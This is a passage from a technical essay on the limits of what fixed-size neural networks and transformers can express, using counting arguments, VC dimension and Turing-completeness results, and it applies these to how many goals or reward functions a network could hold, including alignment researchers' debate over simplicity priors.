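Weight sharing lowers the capacity further. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, applies the same m-by-m grid of weights at every position in a picture. With threshold neurons, its capacity is about m^4 bits, regardless of the number of neurons. Most modern networks use other units, such as the ReLU, which passes on a positive total unchanged and outputs 0 otherwise. Baldi and Vershynin conjectured that networks with ReLUs in their hidden layers follow essentially the same formula. The limit of 2^(bP) holds for these networks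 even if the conjecture is false.

### Getting most of the answers right

A network that cannot express a function exactly might still come close. Baldi and Vershynin give a lower limit on the number of errors. One way to describe a function is to specify the closest function the network can express and list the inputs where the two differ. The first part takes at most C bits, where C is the network's capacity, and each listed input takes n bits. If the function has no description shorter than D bits, the list must have at least about (D − C)/n inputs.

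For the trillion-parameter network and three-token prompts, C is at most 1.6 × 10^13, and D is close to 2^51 for almost every function. The network must therefore get at least about 4.4 × 10^13 prompts wrong, or 1.9% of them.

That still allows 98% accuracy. But listing the errors one at a time describes them inefficiently, and a direct count gives a much stronger result.

Let g be one function that the network can express, and let N = 2^n be the number of rows in its truth table. How many functions agree with g on at least 60% of the rows? Suppose someone goes through g's table and changes each answer with probability 0.4. A particular function that differs from g in k rows then comes up with probability

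0.4^k × 0.6^(N − k).

This gets smaller as k grows, so for any k up to 0.4N it is at least

0.4^(0.4N) × 0.6^(0.6N) = 2^(−0.971N).

The probabilities of all the functions add up to 1, so at most 2^(0.971N) functions can have a probability that large. Therefore, at most 2^(0.971N) functions agree with g on at least 60% of the rows.

This is a tiny fraction of the 2^N functions. Hoeffding's inequality, which *Understanding Machine Learning* uses to bound how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, gives nearly the same figure. If someone fills in a table with fair coin flips, the chance that it matches g on at least 60% of the rows is at most about 2^(−0.029N).

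The network can express at most 2^(bP) functions, so the functions it can match on at least 60% of inputs number at most

2^(bP + 0.971 × 2^n).

For the three-token prompt, bP is 1.6 × 10^13 and 0.971 × 2^51 is about 2.186 × 10^15. They add up to an exponent of about 2.202 × 10^15, compared with 2.252 × 10^15 for all functions. At most one function in 2^(4.9 × 10^13) therefore agrees with some expressible function on at least 60% of inputs.

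A 60% match is a weak requirement, since a network that always gives a function's more common answer matches it on at least half the inputs. For three-token prompts, the same calculation shows that a trillion-parameter network cannot match most functions on even 55% of inputs. With four tokens, the figure falls to 50.02%, so for nearly all functions the network does hardly better than a constant answer.

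These percentages weight every possible input equally. The network could still be right about nearly all the prompts people type, if those prompts are a small enough fraction of the total.

### Universal approximation

Universal approximation theorems are consistent with Shannon's count of the functions a fixed-size network can express, because they allow the network to grow. In the best-known version, a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, provided the hidden layer can be as wide as the function and the desired accuracy require.

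Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version for Boolean functions. Their network follows the row-by-row method for building circuits, with one hidden neuron for each row of the truth table where the output is 1. The n inputs are written as 1 and −1, and each hidden neuron uses its own row as its weights. The weighted total is n if the input matches the row exactly and at most n − 2 otherwise, so a threshold of n − 1 makes the neuron respond only to that row. The method works for every Boolean function, but the hidden layer may need up to 2^n neurons.

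They also prove that if one architecture of threshold neurons can express every function of n bits, its number of neurons must grow exponentially with n. The same is true of sigmoid neurons, which use a smooth curve instead of a sharp threshold. A sigmoid network also needs exponentially many neurons to come within a fixed error of every function of n real numbers between −1 and 1 whose output never changes faster than its input.

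The main obstacle is the number of parameters, not rounding. Most of the theory assumes real numbers and exact arithmetic, which computers don't have, but *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2024) cites proofs that networks using ordinary floating-point numbers can represent almost all functions on those numbers. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, show that a ReLU network can reproduce any function on a digital computer exactly. Their construction places a separate spike at every possible input and scales it to the function's value there. They call the number of parameters this requires in the worst case "wildly infeasible".

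For Boolean functions, Kratsios and colleagues get a smaller network by starting from an efficient circuit of the kind Lupanov found and replacing each gate with a few ReLUs. This takes roughly 5 × 2^n parameters. Networks of threshold neurons with very precise weights can use fewer. According to *VC dimension of partially quantized neural networks in the overparametrized regime* (2021), a result of Baldi and Vershynin implies that two hidden layers, each with about 2^(n/2)/√n neurons, are enough to express every function of n bits. Such a network has about 2^n/n weights, and for large n no network of threshold neurons can express every function with substantially fewer.

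| Network that can express every function of n bits | Parameters in general | Parameters for a three-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden neuron per row | about n × 2^n | about 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Efficient circuit converted to ReLUs | about 5 × 2^n | about 1.1 × 10^16 |
| Minimum for any network with 16-bit parameters | 2^n/16 | about 1.4 × 10^14 |
| Two hidden layers with precise weights | about 2^n/n, times a constant | about 4 × 10^13, times a constant |

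The last figure can be lower than the minimum for 16-bit parameters because a precise weight can carry up to n bits about the function, and n is 51 here. Apart from the constant, the figure also equals the number of gates in Lupanov's circuits.

### Training small networks on every function

There are few enough functions of three or four input bits to try them all. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (Talpir and Schneidman, 2026) did this for small recurrent networks, in which neurons feed their outputs back to one another. Each network had as many neurons as input bits. The input set the neurons' starting states, the neurons updated three times, and an output neuron then computed a 0 or 1 from the result.

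Talpir and Schneidman tried every wiring in which no neuron connects to itself, which gave 64 networks of three neurons and 4,096 networks of four. They trained each network separately on every function with as many input bits as the network had neurons. This made 16,384 pairs of network and function for three neurons and about 268 million for four. Each pair got ten attempts from random starting weights, with up to 500 passes through the complete truth table. A network passed on a function if any attempt ended with every row correct.

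Most networks learned very few functions perfectly. A small group of the three-neuron networks learned many functions, but a large majority learned almost none. All the four-neuron networks learned the two constant functions, but only a small fraction of them could learn a typical function. Most networks still got a high proportion of the rows right on most functions, though this is less impressive with only 16 rows than it would be with a long table. For any function, the better of the two constant answers gets at least eight rows right.

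The number of connections was a poor guide to what a network could learn. Some sparse networks outperformed denser ones, and networks with short loops of two or three neurons did especially well. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in how many of them they can use.

The best case is a network with every allowed connection, which has n^2 + n + 1 parameters, including the output neuron's. For five or more input bits, there were too many functions to test them all, so Talpir and Schneidman trained networks on random samples of functions.

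| Input bits and neurons | Parameters when fully connected | Rows in the truth table | Functions learned perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 8 | essentially all |
| 4 | 21 | 16 | essentially all |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | a small fraction |
| 6 | 43 | 64 | almost none |

Performance collapsed at about the point where the table had more rows than the network had parameters. Talpir and Schneidman point out that this fits the classical result that most functions need exponentially large circuits. But the parameter budget alone doesn't predict a collapse so early. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the five-neuron network has a budget of 992 bits for a table of 32 rows. The limit of 2^(bP) functions wouldn't rule out any function until there were 13 inputs, when the budget would be 5,856 bits and the table would have 8,192 rows.

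Either the networks can express far fewer functions than the parameter budget allows, or training fails to find parameter settings that would work. The experiment cannot fully distinguish these explanations, since ten failed attempts don't prove that no setting works. Training seems to be part of the problem. When Talpir and Schneidman gave the three-neuron networks 10 or 20 updates instead of three to five, the networks learned fewer functions, possibly because gradient descent works less well over long sequences of updates.

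In a clearer example from an older paper, *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions related to their implementation*, Franco (2001) trained a feedforward network with seven hidden neurons and 43 parameters on each of the 65,536 functions of four bits. For each function, the network had to fit only half of the 16 rows in its truth table. The average error on those rows was 0.9% after training, but it was 6.2% for parity and its opposite. Four hidden threshold neurons are enough to compute the parity of four bits, because they can test whether the input has at least one, two, three or four 1s, and the output neuron can combine their outputs with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. Sigmoid neurons with large enough weights can do the same, so a network of this shape could have expressed parity even though training failed to reach it.

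The number of functions the network can express is therefore at least the number learned in such an experiment and at most 2^(bP).

Talpir and Schneidman improved their larger networks by adding neurons that received no input of their own. With ten input bits and no extra neurons, a fully connected network has 111 parameters, while the function's truth table has 1,024 rows. Typical networks of this size couldn't even approximate a randomly chosen function. Accuracy on random ten-bit functions rose rapidly as the total approached 100 neurons, even with sparse wiring. A network of 100 neurons with a quarter of the possible connections has about 2,700 parameters, more than twice the number of rows.

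## Whether exact real-valued weights or repeated computation escape the count

The limit of 2^(bP) functions assumes that each parameter takes b bits. If a weight can be any real number, as mathematicians usually allow, even one neuron has infinitely many settings. Shannon's count also seems to concern circuits that run once, whereas a language model runs again for every token it generates and takes its earlier output as input. Such a network may be able to simulate any computer program. Either property might seem to let a network of fixed size express far more functions than this limit allows.

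### Infinitely many settings and VC dimension

A threshold neuron with two input bits can compute only 14 functions, however finely its weights vary, because most small changes to the weights don't affect its outputs on the four possible inputs. For larger networks, mathematicians measure this kind of limit with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which a class of functions can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers.

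On the inputs 00, 10 and 01, the neuron can produce all eight output patterns. The threshold determines the output on 00, and each weight then determines the output on one of the other two inputs. The neuron cannot compute XOR, so it cannot produce all 16 patterns on the four possible inputs, and its VC dimension is therefore 3.

A single real parameter can give a model infinite VC dimension. One example is the rule "on input k, give the kth binary digit of w". Any list of binary answers, however long, is the start of the binary expansion of some number w, so one parameter can hold an entire truth table. Whether real weights escape Shannon's count therefore depends on which operations the network can perform on them.

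Polynomials are much less flexible than this digit rule. Suppose a network has one weight w, its output for each input is a polynomial in w of degree at most 10, and a positive output means yes. As w increases, the answer to a given input can change only where the polynomial equals 0, which happens at no more than 10 points. For m inputs, there are at most 10m such points, which divide the possible values of w into at most 10m + 1 intervals. Each point and each interval gives one pattern of answers, so there are at most 20m + 1 patterns. Eight inputs have 256 possible patterns, but the network can produce at most 161, so its VC dimension is at most 7.

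With k weights, the points become surfaces that cut a k-dimensional space into regions. Hugh Warren proved in 1968 that m polynomials of degree at most D cut it into at most (4eDm/k)^k regions, if m is at least k. For a fixed network this bound grows only as fast as m^k, while the number of possible patterns is 2^m, so the VC dimension is finite. Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum applied Warren's bound to many kinds of neural network in 1995. In 1997 Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre used a bound by Askold Khovanskii to extend the method to networks with exponentials in their formulas, such as sigmoid networks.

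### Transformers with exact weights

Transformers also use exponentials. Each attention unit, or head, computes a score for every pair of positions in the text, takes the exponential of each score, and uses the results to set how much each position contributes to the others. A text of n tokens has n^2 pairs, so each head computes n^2 exponentials.

*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) proved that a transformer of fixed architecture with exact real weights has VC dimension O(n^4), where the constant factor depends on the architecture but not on the values of the weights.

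The proof turns the transformer into equations that Khovanskii's bound covers. A ReLU either passes its total on or outputs 0, so the proof treats each combination of these cases separately. The number of combinations is exponential in n, but only its logarithm enters the final bound. The proof introduces a new variable z for each division, rewriting z = a/b as zb = a, and handles square roots similarly. For a system with q exponentials, the logarithm of the number of regions is at most on the order of q^2. Since q grows as n^2, this bound grows as n^4.

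The constant is very large for a network with a trillion parameters and 100 layers of 100 heads each. The proof must cover as many inputs at once as there are parameters, so q is about 10^12 × 10^4 × n^2, and the bound on the VC dimension is roughly 10^32 × n^4. For seven tokens this is about 2.4 × 10^35. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, there are 2^119, or about 6.6 × 10^35, possible texts of that length. So even with exact weights, the network cannot express every yes-or-no function of seven tokens. With 16-bit weights, the parameter budget is already too small at three tokens.

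### From VC dimension to the number of functions

The Sauer–Shelah lemma converts the VC dimension into a limit on the number of functions. If a class has VC dimension d on N possible inputs, it contains at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + ... + C(N, d)

functions. For the neuron with two input bits, N is 4 and d is 3, and the sum is 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 15, one more than the true number.

A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it can produce every pattern of answers on that set. The lemma's proof rests on the fact that a class always shatters at least as many sets as it has functions, counting the empty set. This is clear for a single function. In a larger class, some of the functions disagree on some input x, so the class splits into those that answer 0 on x and those that answer 1. Both parts are smaller than the whole class, so by induction each shatters at least as many sets as it has functions.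 Neither part shatters a set containing x, because its members all agree there. If one part shatters a set, so does the whole class. If both parts shatter the same set, the whole class also shatters that set with x added. The whole class therefore shatters at least as many sets as the two parts' totals combined, which is at least its number of functions. No shattered set has more than d members, so the class has no more functions than there are sets of up to d inputs.

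For texts of n single-bit tokens, N is 2^n, and the sum is at most about N^d = 2^(nd). Dooley and colleagues' bound makes d at most a constant times n^4, so a transformer with exact real weights can express at most 2^(O(n^5)) of the 2^(2^n) functions. For any constant c, 2^n exceeds c·n^5 once n is large enough, and the fraction of functions the transformer can express falls towards zero as n grows.

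Some of the excluded functions have more structure than a typical truth table. Dooley and colleagues consider functions of texts made from six symbols, where the answer depends only on how many times each symbol occurs. A text of 100 symbols has about 97 million possible combinations of counts, and the number grows as n^5, where n is the text's length. For long enough texts it exceeds any constant times n^4, so no fixed transformer can express all these functions. The proof doesn't produce an example, and the functions it rules out may not be computable.

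### What infinite precision can do

Dooley and colleagues used exact real numbers to build a one-layer transformer that recognises a set of texts no computer program can recognise. It stores Chaitin's constant, the probability that a universal machine given a random program eventually stops. No program can compute all the digits of this constant. The transformer calculates the share of input bits that are 1s and accepts the text if that share is below the constant. At any particular length, though, this only tests whether the text has fewer than a certain number of 1s, which a single threshold neuron could do. The function is uncomputable only because one stored number gives the right cutoff for infinitely many lengths.

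Two other constructions in the paper store the answers in the position codes, the numbers that mark each token's place in the text. For texts that repeat a single symbol, one trained transformer can give any chosen answer at every length. For texts of two symbols, a single set of weights can express every function of the number of 1s if each function gets its own position codes. There are 2^(n+1) such functions at length n, far below the limit of 2^(O(n^5)).

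A transformer cannot compute the digit rule from earlier. As a number x goes from 0 to 1, its kth binary digit is 1 in 2^(k−1) separate intervals. With the rest of the input held fixed, a transformer can output 1 in at most 2^(O(n^4)) separate intervals. It therefore cannot read digits past a position of about a constant times n^4, whereas a truth table stored in one number would occupy 2^n digits.

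Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that recurrent networks with real weights can compute any function if they have enough time. The network stores the function's truth table in a weight and extracts the digits step by step, which can take around 2^n steps. Shannon's count therefore doesn't limit networks that have both exact weights and exponential running time.

Computers do not store weights as exact real numbers. A 16-bit parameter can take at most 65,536 values, and a network with P parameters of b bits each can express at most 2^(bP) functions, however long it runs. *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (Wei, Chen and Ma, 2022) gives an example of a theorem that depends on ignoring this limited precision, in which an earlier construction by Park and colleagues memorises any yes-or-no labels for m examples with far fewer than m parameters. There are 2^m ways to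 label m examples, so if a network with 10,000 parameters can memorise any labels for a million examples, its parameters must average at least 100 bits each.

Real hardware rounds its results, and Dooley and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover rounding. They argue that trained models don't depend on it, because engineers routinely reduce the precision of a model's weights without a catastrophic loss of accuracy. The evidence is somewhat mixed. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Every Bit Counts*, cite a test in which reducing the language model BERT to 8-bit arithmetic lowered its average score from 84.06% to 79.61%. They also prove that for every p there is a string-equality function that a one-layer transformer can compute with p bits of precision but not with p − 1. Rounding doesn't change the limit on the number of functions, because the network has at most 2^(bP) settings whether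 it rounds or not.

### Counting programs

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape to work on. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate any other from a description of it. A system is Turing complete if, with suitable instructions, it can compute everything that Turing machines can.

Repetition adds to what a transformer can do. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare transformers with circuits. If the precision stays fixed as the input grows, one pass through a transformer can compute only what a constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute. By Håstad's theorem, this excludes parity for long enough inputs. A transformer can compute much more if it can write intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought, and read them back. With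 a polynomial number of these tokens and slowly growing precision, one type of transformer recognises exactly the problems in P. With no limit on the number of tokens, transformers can simulate any Turing machine.

The extra power doesn't increase the number of functions that a parameter budget allows. Each setting of the parameters still computes one function, even if it takes a million passes to do so. The same is true of a universal machine. There are 2^i strings of i bits, so the number of programs with at most L bits is

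1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^L = 2^(L+1) − 1.

Many of these programs never stop, and many others compute the same function as another program. If L = 1.6 × 10^13, the number of bits in the trillion-parameter network's parameters, there are fewer than twice as many programs as the network has settings. Both numbers are negligible compared with the 2^(2^51) possible functions on three-token prompts.

Every function of n bits has a program, because a program can contain the whole truth table. A universal machine can therefore compute any such function in the same sense that a large enough circuit can. But most functions have no program much shorter than their truth table, and if the length of the program is fixed, Shannon's count applies to programs as it does to circuits of fixed size.

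A short program can compute one of the hardest functions of n bits by exhaustive search, but it runs far too slowly to be useful. A circuit for the same function needs about 2^n/n gates.

Programs can also handle inputs of any length, while a circuit has a fixed number of inputs. A program for parity processes each bit with the same few instructions, but a circuit needs another gate for each extra bit, so its description grows with the input. Some functions therefore have much shorter descriptions as programs than as circuits, even though the number of functions with a description of a given length is about the same for both.

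### Turing completeness at finite precision

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that one fixed transformer, with a constant number of bits in its parameters, can compute any computable function if the prompt contains a description of a suitable Turing machine. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a transformer that computes different functions when only the prompt changes. Text or memory from outside the network adds its own bits, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens at 17 bits each can select among up to 2^17,000 functions without changing the parameters.

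In Li and Wang's theorem, the context window, the text the model can read at once, can grow with the memory the computation needs. Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that many proofs of Turing completeness depend on assumptions like this. If a longer input requires a larger window or more precise numbers, the proof describes a family of transformers, one for each input length, much like a family of circuits, whereas a deployed model has one window size and one level of precision.

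Cui and colleagues then asked what a fixed transformer can do when the text outgrows its window. They found that the answer depends on how the surrounding software manages the text:

| How the software handles long text | Memory available to the computation |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a summary | constant |
| Drops the first token and adds the new one at the end | proportional to the length of the input |
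| Does the same but can add two tokens at a time | unlimited |
| Lets the model read and write external memory | unlimited |

A system with unlimited memory can be Turing complete. If text moves through the context window like a queue, a two-token window is enough to simulate any Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input. If the model can also add two tokens while removing one, the queue can grow as long as the computation requires.

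A counting argument shows that summaries can lose information the system needs. Suppose the window holds 100,000 tokens of 17 bits each, or 1.7 million bits, and the system has to decide whether two strings of two million bits are equal. After reading the first string, it can be in one of at most about 2^1,700,000 states, but there are 2^2,000,000 possible strings, so at least two different strings must leave it in the same state. If the second string matches one of these two, the system will give the same answer whichever of them it read first, and in one case that answer will be wrong. Wei and colleagues use a similar argument to show that recurrent networks with finite precision and a fixed number of neurons cannot simulate every Turing machine.

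Fixed precision limits a transformer even if its context window is unlimited. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer of fixed precision cannot correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. Rounding makes its position codes repeat and turns some very small attention weights into 0. If a section of the input repeats often enough, the transformer can no longer give a different answer for each number of repetitions.

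However, the required precision may grow very slowly. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Brosamle and Eckstein simulate Turing machines with transformers. The number of bits needed for the attention weights grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. For 2^64 steps, this double logarithm is 6 in base 2.

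Qiao and colleagues also proved that an agent built from fixed-precision transformers, an external memory and simple tools is Turing complete. They tested a version of this agent on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. One call to a language model chose the next operation, another carried it out, and a tool wrote the result back into memory. With three older open models, the agent beat a single response from the same model by 23, 18 and 35 percentage points on the longest expressions. On short expressions it sometimes did no better or did worse, because an error in any step made the final answer wrong. The experiment illustrates the value of external memory, but the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length.

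If the model, its software and the initial contents of its memory take B bits altogether, they can be set up in at most 2^B ways. None of these results raises the number of functions above 2^B.

### Programs and circuits as hypotheses

The choice between programs and circuits matters more for a learner that prefers short descriptions. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2021) compares two idealised learners. One picks the shortest program that fits its examples, and the other picks the circuit with the shortest description. The comparison ignores how long either search takes.

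The number of examples needed to guarantee good learning is roughly proportional to the length of the target function's shortest description. If that description is L bits long, the learner never chooses a longer one, so it has fewer than 2^(L+1) candidates to rule out. Each random example has a fixed chance of eliminating a candidate that often gives wrong answers, so doubling the number of candidates requires only a fixed number of extra examples.

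A program can include a circuit's description and standard instructions for evaluating it. It therefore needs to be at most a constant longer than the description, and the guarantee for programs is at most a constant factor worse. Circuits, however, can need far more examples than programs. Pinon and colleagues use a function like the hard one above, which a program finds by searching through all the functions and circuits. Learning it with programs takes a number of examples that doesn't grow with n, while learning it with circuits takes at least on the order of 2^n/n.

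Most of this advantage depends on programs that take far too long to run. If programs may run for only a polynomial number of steps, n^c, the guarantee can establish an advantage of at most order n^c × (log n)^2. The true advantage can be at least nearly proportional to n. Whether it can grow much faster than n is connected to major open problems. If it can't, P and NP are different. A proof from the guarantee that it can would show that some problem in P needs circuits of size greater than n^(1+τ), for some τ above 0. The 2026 lower bound of N(log N)^η for a function in P doesn't settle this, since it is smaller than N^(1+τ) for every positive τ once N is large.

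These results hold for circuits and simple neural networks, but Pinon and colleagues exclude networks that reuse their weights. A transformer applies the same weights at every position and may run many times, so it shares some of the advantages of a program. The gap between programs and modern language models is therefore probably smaller than the comparison suggests.

### The dispute over fixed size

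In a 2024 exchange with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, Belrose objected that training only adjusts a computation "of fixed structure, size, and runtime". She concluded that Solomonoff's universal prior, which weights hypotheses by program length, is irrelevant, as are similar priors based on circuit size or speed. She thought research on how actual networks generalise should replace them.

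Hubinger replied that restricting the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size was trivially easy, and that he usually did so himself. Belrose doubted this and asked for an example, such as a version of Solomonoff's method whose programs all have the same length. Hubinger said his main criticism was instead about the difference between counting functions and counting parameter settings.

Shannon's count supports Belrose's description of the search. A prior over all programs gives some weight to every computable function, but a network with a fixed number of parameters cannot express most functions once its inputs are long enough. Such a network also cannot run the exhaustive searches that make some short programs powerful. Anyone whose argument gives weight to functions the network can't compute has to explain why they matter for it.

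A language model's runtime is fixed only for each pass through the network, and writing 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes. If 10,000 tokens is the maximum, the whole process is still equivalent to one fixed circuit in which the same parameters appear 10,000 times. That circuit can express functions that a single pass can't, but each can express at most 2^(bP) functions.

Simplicity priors can still be relevant when size is fixed, and the example Belrose asked for is not hard to construct. Suppose a universal machine reads each possible 1,000-bit string until it reaches the end of a program, and ignores the rest. A 100-bit program is then the beginning of 2^900 strings, which is a share of 2^−100. A 110-bit program has a share of 2^−110, which is 1,024 times smaller. Solomonoff's rule would give these programs the same weights. The only programs excluded are those longer than 1,000 bits, though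 one could also discard any that take more than a million steps.

Circuits can work in a similar way. If every circuit has exactly 20,000 gates, a function that needs only ten leaves the rest free to sit idle or be arranged redundantly, while a function that needs all 20,000 leaves none free. So a search over objects of one size can still favour simple functions, and Hubinger was right that a fixed size is no obstacle to the formalism.

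But the possibility of such a restriction doesn't show that gradient descent follows the resulting prior. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies transformers that run in a loop, with constant-precision weights and as much working space as they need. It finds that the smallest total size of the weights that can compute a function is proportional to K/log K for large K, where K is the length of the function's shortest program. The logarithm appears because the position of each nonzero weight also carries information. Many training methods push weights towards zero, so the best possible solution under such a method could resemble a short program.

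Musat's theorem concerns networks of any size, and it describes the best solution rather than the one that training finds. He also tested whether random weights would reproduce the universal prior, and his partial results were negative. When he let the networks grow while drawing their weights independently from the same distribution, either networks with small weights became vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks produced any output. The functions that a looped network can compute with small weights can thus match those with short programs, but drawing weights at random favours other networks.

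## Goals treated as functions, and how many a network could hold

Shannon's counting argument applies to functions, so it limits the goals a network can have only if goals are functions or if different goals require different functions. AI researchers use "goal" to mean a policy, a reward or utility function, or an objective represented inside a system, and the argument applies differently to each.

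### Policies, rewards and internal objectives

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Suppose a mouse in a maze of 36 squares can try to move in four directions from each square. A policy gives one direction for each square, so there are 4^36 = 2^72 policies. A language model's policy is a function from the text so far to the next token, so the limit of 2^(bP) functions applies to policies too.

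A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and a *utility function* assigns one to the outcome as a whole. "1 for reaching the cheese, 0 otherwise" is a reward function. A reward function can be much shorter than the policy that earns the most reward. If the cheese can be on any square except the mouse's own, there are 36 × 35 = 1,260 situations and 2^2,520 policies, but the reward function stays the same. A network doesn't output its reward function, so somebody has to infer it from the network's actions or look for it inside the network.

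An *internally represented objective* is a part of a system that scores possible results and is used by the rest of the system to choose actions. Two mice can share a policy even if only one has such a part. One might plan each route by imagining the cheese at the end, while the other has a separate habit for each situation.

### When two reward functions are the same goal

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which route through the maze is best, and neither do some less obvious changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions lead to the same behaviour or the same preferences. In the paper's setting, a reward depends on the current state s, the action and the next state s′, and each step of delay multiplies its value by a discount γ.

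One such change, *potential shaping*, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, where Φ is a function of the state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 on one square of the maze and 0 everywhere else. Entering that square adds 9 to the reward. Leaving it on the next step subtracts 10, which is worth 9 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. Staying there subtracts 1 per step, and if the mouse never leaves, the discounted losses also add up to 9. No route therefore gains anything from the change.

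How many reward functions fit a given policy depends on how the agent chooses. An optimal agent's policy shows only which actions are best in each state, so every reward function that makes the same actions best will fit. Some models of behaviour instead assume an agent that makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they lose more reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that the policy of such an agent determines the reward function up to potential shaping and changes that leave each action's average reward the same. Multiplying the rewards by ten changes this agent's policy, because each mistake then loses more reward and so becomes rarer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions of this kind for the three models of behaviour most common in the field.

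These equivalences can change the number of goals enormously. Suppose a utility function gives one of 256 values to each of eight outcomes:

| What the agent's choices reveal | Two utility functions are the same goal if | Number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| The exact values | they are identical | 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Preferences between gambles | one is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant | about 5.6 × 10^17 |
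| Preferences between any two outcomes | they rank the outcomes alike | 545,835 |
| The best outcomes when all eight are available | they have the same best outcomes | 255 |

The condition for gambles is a classic result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Chalmers (2025) similarly notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that utility has no obvious absolute scale and arguably comes down to preference.

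Every policy also maximises some reward function. If every reward is 0, every policy is optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate this with a maze that contains no cheese, where wandering at random gets as much cheese as any other policy. Even a policy made up by flipping coins is uniquely optimal for a reward function that gives 1 for each action that follows it and 0 for any other. So we learn very little from being told that a network maximises a reward function, unless the function concerns results or is much simpler than the policy.

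Two reward functions can also be equivalent in one environment and not in another. Suppose one square is slippery, and a mouse that steps on it slides left or right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 in both cases. Another gives 100 for sliding left and −98 for sliding right, which also averages 1. The mouse's behavior on this floor can't reveal which function it has. If someone tilts the floor so that the mouse always slides right, the first function still gives 1 for stepping there, but the second gives −98. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, for any actions whose effects differ between two environments, a reward function equivalent to the original in the first environment can have any average rewards in the second. The proof requires that rewards can depend on the next state. Goals that count as one during training may therefore have to be counted separately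 once the system is in use.

### Outcomes with 100 features

Suppose an outcome has 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether the barn is red and whether the gate is open. There are then 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible outcomes. The simplest kind of goal divides them into good and bad, so it is a Boolean function of 100 bits. A typical function of this kind takes about 1.3 × 10^30 bits to write down, so a network would need about 8 × 10^28 parameters of 16 bits to store it.

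A goal chosen at random from all possible functions would be a strange one. Changing any one feature of a good outcome would make it bad about half the time. A red barn might be good on a farm with a pond and bad on the same farm without one, but opening the gate might reverse both judgments.

A weighted sum is closer to what people usually mean by a goal. Each feature has an eight-bit weight between −128 and 127, and an outcome is good if the weights of its features add up to more than 0. The 100 weights take 800 bits, so there are up to 2^800 such goals, or about 7 × 10^240. This is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but a negligible fraction of the 2^(2^100) ways to sort the outcomes. The fraction is at most 2^(800 − 2^100), and the 800 is too small to change the first 27 digits of 2^100.

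A single threshold neuron can compute each of these goals, so finer weights could not raise their number above 2^10,000. The goals also can't include an XOR preference, such as wanting exactly one of two lights to be on, without extra weights for combinations of features. There are 4,950 pairs of features, so giving each pair a weight takes another 39,600 bits. The trillion-parameter network's 16 trillion bits are enough for a separate weight on every combination of up to eight features, but adding the combinations of nine would bring the total to 16.8 trillion. A goal that depends on all 100 features at once can still take few bits if it follows a rule, such as wanting an odd number of features to be present.

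| How the goal is specified | Bits | Number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on every outcome | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2^(1.3 × 10^30) |
| Weights on combinations of up to eight features | 1.6 × 10^12 | at most 2^(1.6 × 10^12) |
| Weights on single features | 800 | at most 2^800 |
| A choice from 2^50 known concepts | 50 | at most 2^50 |

### Pointing at a concept the network already has

The last row of the table describes a goal that a network specifies by reference. To predict text about honesty, a language model needs some representation of honesty. Its goal could then consist of a pointer to that representation and a direction to pursue it, without defining honesty a second time.

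Carlsmith estimated how many parameters this could save. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes about a million parameters on average. A pointer to a concept is far smaller, since a 50-bit label could pick out any one of 2^50 concepts. At one parameter per bit, the label would take 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

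Even 50 bits is probably too many, because a budget of 16 trillion bits couldn't hold 2^50 (about 10^15) concepts separately. Most of them would have to be combinations of others. To distinguish 10,000 concepts, 14 bits are enough.

The number of bits in the pointer doesn't limit how complicated the goal is as a function. A pointer to "honesty" takes as much space as a pointer to "yellow" if the labels have the same length, although honesty is much harder to recognise. Carlsmith considers a network whose simpler concepts have shorter labels, as if it kept them in a database with the simplest first, but he sees no strong reason to expect this.

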